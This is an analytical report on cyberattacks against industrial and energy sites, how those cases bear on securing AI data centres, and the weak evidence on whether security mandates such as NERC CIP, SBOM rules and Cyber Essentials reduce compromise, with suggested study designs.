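Suppose attackers break into 100 industrial sites, 80 through exposed devices and 20 through suppliers. If owners detect half of the intrusions through exposed devices and a tenth of those through suppliers, they will find 40 and two respectively. Suppliers would then account for about 5% of known intrusions but 20% of all intrusions. These detection rates are invented, and the undercount of supplier intrusions could be smaller because one discovery at a supplier can reveal all of its affected customers.

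Owners also mistake sabotage for breakdowns. Contractors were working at the smaller Polish plant on the day of the attack, so its managers blamed them for the stoppage and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that morning. If the attackers had chosen a different day, the event might have been recorded as an engineer's mistake. The US Defense Department is still investigating the August 2026 freezer failures at military stores as suspected hacking. MeriTalk reports that Reuters identified at least six affected stores but could not establish whether investigators had found the cause.

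The known victims also tended to have weak defences, and an attacker who can log in with a default password has no need to compromise a supplier. A data centre that has fixed its exposure and passwords should expect a larger share of its remaining risk to come from suppliers, stolen credentials and undisclosed flaws. The table therefore supports making those fixes first, but it is less useful for deciding what a well-defended site should do next.

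### How far these sites resemble an AI data centre

Data centres most closely resemble the attacked energy and industrial systems in their equipment. They also use Modbus controllers, protective relays, serial converters and remote-access gateways, and their suppliers may install mobile modems. Claroty has found flaws in Trane's Tracer controllers, which manage heating and cooling in buildings, and in the Danfoss and Copeland products, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*. A data centre with its own generators or substation may have a link to the grid operator much like the one at the Polish wind farm. Its owner should find out whether other customers' devices can reach that link.

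The sites differ more. Wind-farm substations have no staff, and many of the attacked shops were closed for the night or belonged to small businesses without a security team. A large data centre is staffed, and its owner can afford to monitor the plant network. A new one can start with no default passwords. But a large data centre has many identical controllers, which would make an attack easy to repeat. At the Polish farms, the attackers appear to have partly automated the damage, working through the devices in order of network address.

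Data centres also have less time to respond. Frozen food can survive a brief interruption in cooling, but the Athens technician's two hours would be far too long for accelerators. Lasting damage is more likely to affect the cooling equipment than the chips. Cooling Post's *Keeping systems safe from cyber attacks* mentions an attack on an Israeli food processor in which the intruders reprogrammed refrigeration controllers and destroyed the compressors. Chillers also contain compressors, and a data centre could wait a long time for replacements, which is another reason for the equipment itself to enforce safe limits.

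These cases are a poor guide to the theft of model weights. Most of the attackers wanted to cause disruption, and many worked quickly and left obvious damage. Someone stealing a model would want to stay hidden. The attack on the larger Polish plant is the closest match, because the attackers spent months stealing credentials and used the same remote-access tools as the staff, which made their activity hard to tell from normal work.

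## Judge whether mandates have reduced compromise

The attacks on heating plants, wind farms and refrigerators show which protections could have stopped an intruder. They don't show whether a legal duty gets those protections installed, or whether sites under such a duty suffer fewer break-ins. No published study of the energy sector appears to have measured break-ins in this way. Most of the evidence concerns earlier steps, and a rule can succeed at an early step and fail at a later one. The table takes a rule on suppliers' remote access as an example:

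| Outcome | What an evaluator would count | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Companies with a written procedure for ending a supplier's session | Staff ignore the procedure between audits |
| Better practice | Companies whose staff do end the sessions | A forgotten modem bypasses the gateway |
| Fewer exposed flaws, or faster fixes | Supplier connections that outsiders can reach | Attackers log in with a stolen password instead |
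| Fewer compromises | Sites that an attacker entered | Owners never notice the intruder |

### Audits of the grid standards

North America's power industry has the longest record with mandates. NERC's CIP standards became compulsory in 2008, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, has run its own audits every year since fiscal year 2016. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) covers the latest published round. Auditors interviewed staff, watched them work, inspected equipment and checked documents. They found that most procedures met the requirements but that possible violations and security risks remained. FERC reached almost the same conclusion in its 2021 and 2024 reports.

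The audits measure compliance, and only at "several" unnamed companies, so outsiders cannot tell how typical those companies are. They also cover only the equipment that companies have placed under the rules. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 MW of generation must meet stricter requirements, and FERC found that some companies had left small generators out of the total. Its auditors have seen companies operate more than 500 small generators with a combined rating above 1,700 MVA, probably enough to cross the threshold. Industrial Defender's *What Is NERC CIP*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, describes utilities splitting their systems to keep equipment out of the stricter categories.

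Counts of violations are also hard to interpret. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026), five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance that year. The standards require perfect compliance, so a utility that installs 999 patches on time and one late has committed a violation. The total doesn't distinguish that late patch from an unguarded control centre.

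### What people who work under the standards report

The best recent study of the CIP standards in practice is *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025). It is based on interviews with 22 US professionals who had written, applied or audited the standards, or advised companies on them. All 22 said the standards give the industry a baseline of security. Seventeen considered fines essential, and 12 thought the current fines were too weak to deter violations.

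Sixteen of the same people said that some utilities pull staff off operations and maintenance to prepare for audits, and ten thought the effort outweighed the security benefit. One estimated that a company had spent 2,000 hours gathering evidence. Nine described mock audits in which staff rehearse their answers, which is another reason to doubt that a good audit result reflects everyday practice.

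Some rules also prevent better practice. One CIP standard requires passwords to mix several types of character, so staff can't use long, simple passphrases, which many security specialists now prefer. A new standard can take two to four years to come into force, so a detailed rule may be out of date by then. The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, instead leaves the details to each company, and one interviewee said many utilities had struggled to put a plan into effect.

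Sahin and colleagues recruited 22 interviewees through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts. The interviewees build careers on these standards, so they may judge the standards' value more favourably. But the researchers asked about difficulties, which would draw out complaints. The interviews can show what problems exist, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

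Older evaluations rely on opinion too. Ladendorff (2014) collected the views of industry security professionals for a dissertation and warned that a compliant company may still be unable to withstand an attack. *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* describes work by Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton that found the regulations imperfect but a possible way to improve how the industry manages risk. For *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) interviewed more than 40 people about US policy for several kinds of critical infrastructure. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, raises the question of whether the belief that the standards made the grid more secure is supported by any data or "only speculation".

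### Almost no incidents to count

Grid companies must report actual and attempted compromises of protected systems. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts 16 reports in four years: two in 2021, eight in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2024. None met the definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident", which broadly means that an attacker compromised or disrupted a protected system. The three reports for 2024 describe repeated failed logins at two companies and a network scan that a firewall blocked. The industry filed one report in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025* (2026).

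Much of this is more likely due to companies reporting very little than to the standards working. FERC suspected that the old threshold hid the real scale of the threat, so companies have had to report attempts since January 2021, yet the number of reports barely changed. NERC then questioned about 30 companies and concluded in its *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) that the standard lets each company use subjective criteria for what counts as an attempt. All of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees called the definitions unclear, and eight said that distrust of the authorities discourages reporting. NERC has been working on a clearer threshold.

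There is also no good comparison for the numbers. Nobody collected similar reports before 2008, and the rules reached all the large grid companies at about the same time. The small local utilities outside the rules are a poor comparison because they run different equipment and probably attract different attackers.

### SBOM trials and rules

In 2021 Idaho National Laboratory began a trial in which utilities and their suppliers produced and exchanged SBOMs. It followed a similar exercise between hospitals and makers of medical devices. Both tested whether suppliers could produce the lists and customers could read them. The organisers of the two trials do not appear to have published figures on whether participants found flaws sooner or suffered fewer attacks. The participants were volunteers, so they were probably better prepared than the companies a mandate would reach.

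US medical devices are the closest thing to a test of compulsory SBOMs. Since March 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to include an SBOM when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell. The rule produces SBOMs because makers can't sell without approval. But the law requires makers to give the SBOM to the FDA, not to the hospitals that would have to use it when a flaw appears. Comparing new and old devices wouldn't show whether SBOMs reduce compromise, because new devices also have more modern software and longer support ahead of them, and the hospitals that can afford them may have better security staff.

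The UK has banned shared default passwords on consumer products, such as cameras and smart doorbells, since April 2024. The ban targets the weakness that let attackers into many of the energy and refrigeration sites, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing the passwords on two units. No evaluation of its effect on break-ins seems to exist. Any effect would take years to appear in full because old devices remain in use. Manufacturers also often sell one design in many countries, so the ban may improve products in France as well, and a comparison of the two countries would then understate its effect.

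### Deadlines for fixing exploited flaws

There is better data on how quickly organisations fix flaws. Under a 2021 directive, US civilian agencies have to fix every flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by a set date, while other organisations can use the catalogue voluntarily. In 2023 CISA reported that organisations it monitors fixed listed flaws about nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and about 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and critical-infrastructure companies.

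If federal agencies would have improved at the same pace as the other organisations without the directive, it left them with about 60% fewer long-exposed flaws than they would have had (0.28 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.41). That assumption may be wrong, because agencies may have started with a larger backlog of easy fixes, and they receive help from CISA along with the deadline. The other organisations had signed up for CISA's scans, so they were probably more careful than average, which would make the directive look weaker than it is. Comparing listed with unlisted flaws is less informative, because anybody would hurry to fix a flaw that attackers are using, even without a mandate.

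The CISA figures are still the strongest evidence that a mandate changes exposure, but they mostly concern ordinary IT, where a patch takes minutes. The manufacturer of a chiller controller might not have written a fix by the same deadline.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Only the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has a figure that comes close to measuring actual compromise. Companies are certified for meeting five basic controls, including software updates and limits on access. The scheme is voluntary, but many government contracts require it. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Ministers later quoted a figure of 92%. In an October 2024 speech, the UK government said it could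 "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

The figures don't prove that certification reduces compromise. Fewer than 1% of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, and those that did are unlikely to be typical. DSIT found that certified organisations rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those that had never been certified. It suspects that the certified organisations may already have been more inclined to be secure.

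Suppose careful companies make one claim a year for every 100 policies and careless ones make five. If only careful companies get certified, they will make 80% fewer claims than the rest even if certification has no effect. This is an extreme case, but it matches the headline figure. The insurance may also widen the gap, because certified companies get it at no extra cost and some may forget they have it, whereas the others presumably bought it because they expected to need it.

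DSIT surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Among the holders, 35% said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it. This is good evidence that a contract can make companies adopt controls. A fairer test of whether mandates reduce compromise would compare claims from these companies with claims from similar companies whose contracts didn't require certification, but DSIT didn't have the data to do this.

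The evidence on suppliers is even thinner. According to the speech, organisations have fewer incidents through third parties if they require those parties to be certified. In DSIT's survey, only 8% of users had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### The case for mandates

Voluntary advice against default passwords and exposed controllers is decades old, and attackers were still using both in 2026. A company that skimps on security saves money, while its customers and neighbours bear much of the damage. A mandate changes that incentive and protects buyers who couldn't negotiate the same terms themselves. Small utilities may also need a mandate's instructions. Seven of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees said small utilities want a rule that tells them exactly what to do, because they lack the staff to work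 it out.

Some evidence suggests that mandates have reduced compromise. Contract requirements led companies to get Cyber Essentials certificates, and agencies under a deadline reduced their exposed flaws faster than organisations without one. Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, argues that CIP hugely reduced risk at utilities that previously had no security programme, because they had to put up a perimeter and start patching. An article from SANS calls the difference on covered systems "undeniable". The article has no control group, but nobody seriously claims that a utility is safer without a firewall.

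Mandates without enforcement do much worse. Greig reports that most of the civilian agencies required to inventory their operational technology by September 2024 still hadn't fully done so when a watchdog checked.

### The case that mandates divert effort into paperwork

Peterson also makes the opposing case about utilities that already had a reasonable programme, arguing that they stopped reducing the risk of attack and began reducing the risk of a fine. Most security teams are small, so the engineer who collects screenshots for an auditor is often the one who would otherwise be checking the firewall. A rule can also reward a company for keeping equipment out of its scope, which some utilities have done.

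The US budget office took a similar view in January 2026, when it made collecting attestation forms optional for agencies. Vought called the process "unproven", and nobody had published an evaluation of it. But MeriTalk reports that the government approved the form only in March 2024, so there had been less than two years to gather evidence.

FERC estimates in a Federal Register notice (2026) that 1,492 US companies spend 833,369 hours and $64.4 million a year on paperwork for the CIP standards. That averages about 560 hours and $43,000 each, though about 400 companies with the more important systems spend far more. The total is small for an industry with revenue of nearly $500 billion. The estimate may be too low, since it allows each of those 400 companies 600 hours a year for nine of the standards, whereas the company in Sahin and colleagues' example spent 2,000 hours on evidence for an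 audit. It also leaves out the cost of security equipment.

Cost is therefore a weak objection. The stronger one is that the paperwork takes up scarce specialists' time, and eight interviewees described a shortage of staff. The paperwork burden is well documented and plausibly displaces security work, but no study has measured what those specialists would otherwise have done with the time.

### Why 7,300 sites are needed

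Compromises are rare, at least the ones that owners notice, so even a useful rule has a small effect on the total. Suppose 2% of sites are compromised each year and a rule cuts that by 30%, to 1.4%. A researcher compares a group under the rule with a group outside it for one year. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a risk of no more than 5% of announcing a difference that is only luck. The number of sites needed in each group is about

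n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.014. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.0334 ÷ 0.000036, or about 7,300 sites in each group. In an average year, 146 sites in the first group and 102 in the second would be compromised.

These standards cover 1,492 companies across the whole US grid. Even if half of them could be exempted for a year, the researcher would have only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the effect. Counting each company's sites separately would help less than it seems to, because sites with the same owner often share passwords and suppliers. In Poland, one set of attacks hit at least 30 farms on one day. There are also far fewer than 14,600 large AI data centres.

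Undetected compromises make the problem worse. If owners notice only half of them, the observed rates fall to 1% and 0.7%, and each group needs about 14,700 sites. A rule can also change the share that owners notice. If sites outside the rule detect 40% of compromises, and sites under it detect 60% because the rule makes them monitor their networks, the recorded rates will be 0.8% and 0.84%. The rule would then appear to have slightly increased compromises, even though it prevented nearly a third of them.

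Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation* concludes that a requirement isn't really performance-based if nobody can measure the outcome. Regulators could not check compliance with a law that told data centres to "reduce compromise", so the law has to require something they can observe.

### Designs that need fewer sites

Time to patch is a better measure for a small study because researchers can record it at every site, including those that nobody attacks. If sites take 60 days on average to protect a vulnerable device, with a standard deviation of 40 days, and a rule cuts that average by 15 days, a study would need only about 112 sites in each group to detect the difference. Researchers should count the days from disclosure of the flaw until staff patch or isolate the device. Isolation should count because many plant controllers can't be patched quickly. An independent team should choose which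 devices to check, because otherwise a site with a poor inventory will look fast when it has missed its slowest devices.

Researchers could evaluate an SBOM mandate with a similar trial. They would give SBOMs to a randomly chosen half of the sites, name a component without warning, and time how long staff at each site take to list every affected device. This would test the main benefit SBOMs are supposed to bring, and the energy trials could have included it.

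Staggered start dates solve a different problem, the lack of a comparison group. For example, an evaluator could randomly assign 120 sites to four groups of 30 that start six months apart. For the first 18 months, some sites would be under the rule while others waited, and each site could also be compared with its own past. Every site would eventually be covered, and auditors and suppliers would have a steadier workload. NERC's new standard for monitoring control networks, CIP-015, already has staggered deadlines, but control centres go first because they matter most, so the early and late groups will differ in more than their start date. A cloud company with dozens of buildings could randomise start dates more easily than a regulator could.

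The waiting sites may prepare early, and a supplier that improves its firmware for the first group will probably ship the new version to everyone. Either would make the rule look less effective than it is. The researcher can limit this by recording what each site has installed.

A size threshold can sometimes replace the lottery. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover a company's own data centre of 10 MW or more, so a researcher could compare sites just above and just below that size. This works only if owners don't adjust the size of their sites to avoid the rule, and the utilities that split up their systems show that some will.

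Red-team tests, in which hired specialists attack a site with its owner's permission, come closest to measuring compromise. If the testers reach the plant controls at 60% of sites without a rule and 30% of sites with it, about 40 sites in each group are enough to detect the difference. The testers should have the same number of days at every site and shouldn't know which group it belongs to. At a working data centre, they should stop once they are able to send a command, then test that command on a spare controller.

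Red-team results measure whether an attack would succeed, not how often real attackers try. They also depend on the testers' habits. A team that always begins with stolen passwords would find little benefit in signed firmware, even if signed firmware would stop a different attacker. The attack plan should therefore include the routes the rule is meant to close, such as a supplier's connection or an old firmware release, and the researcher should publish the plan before the first test.
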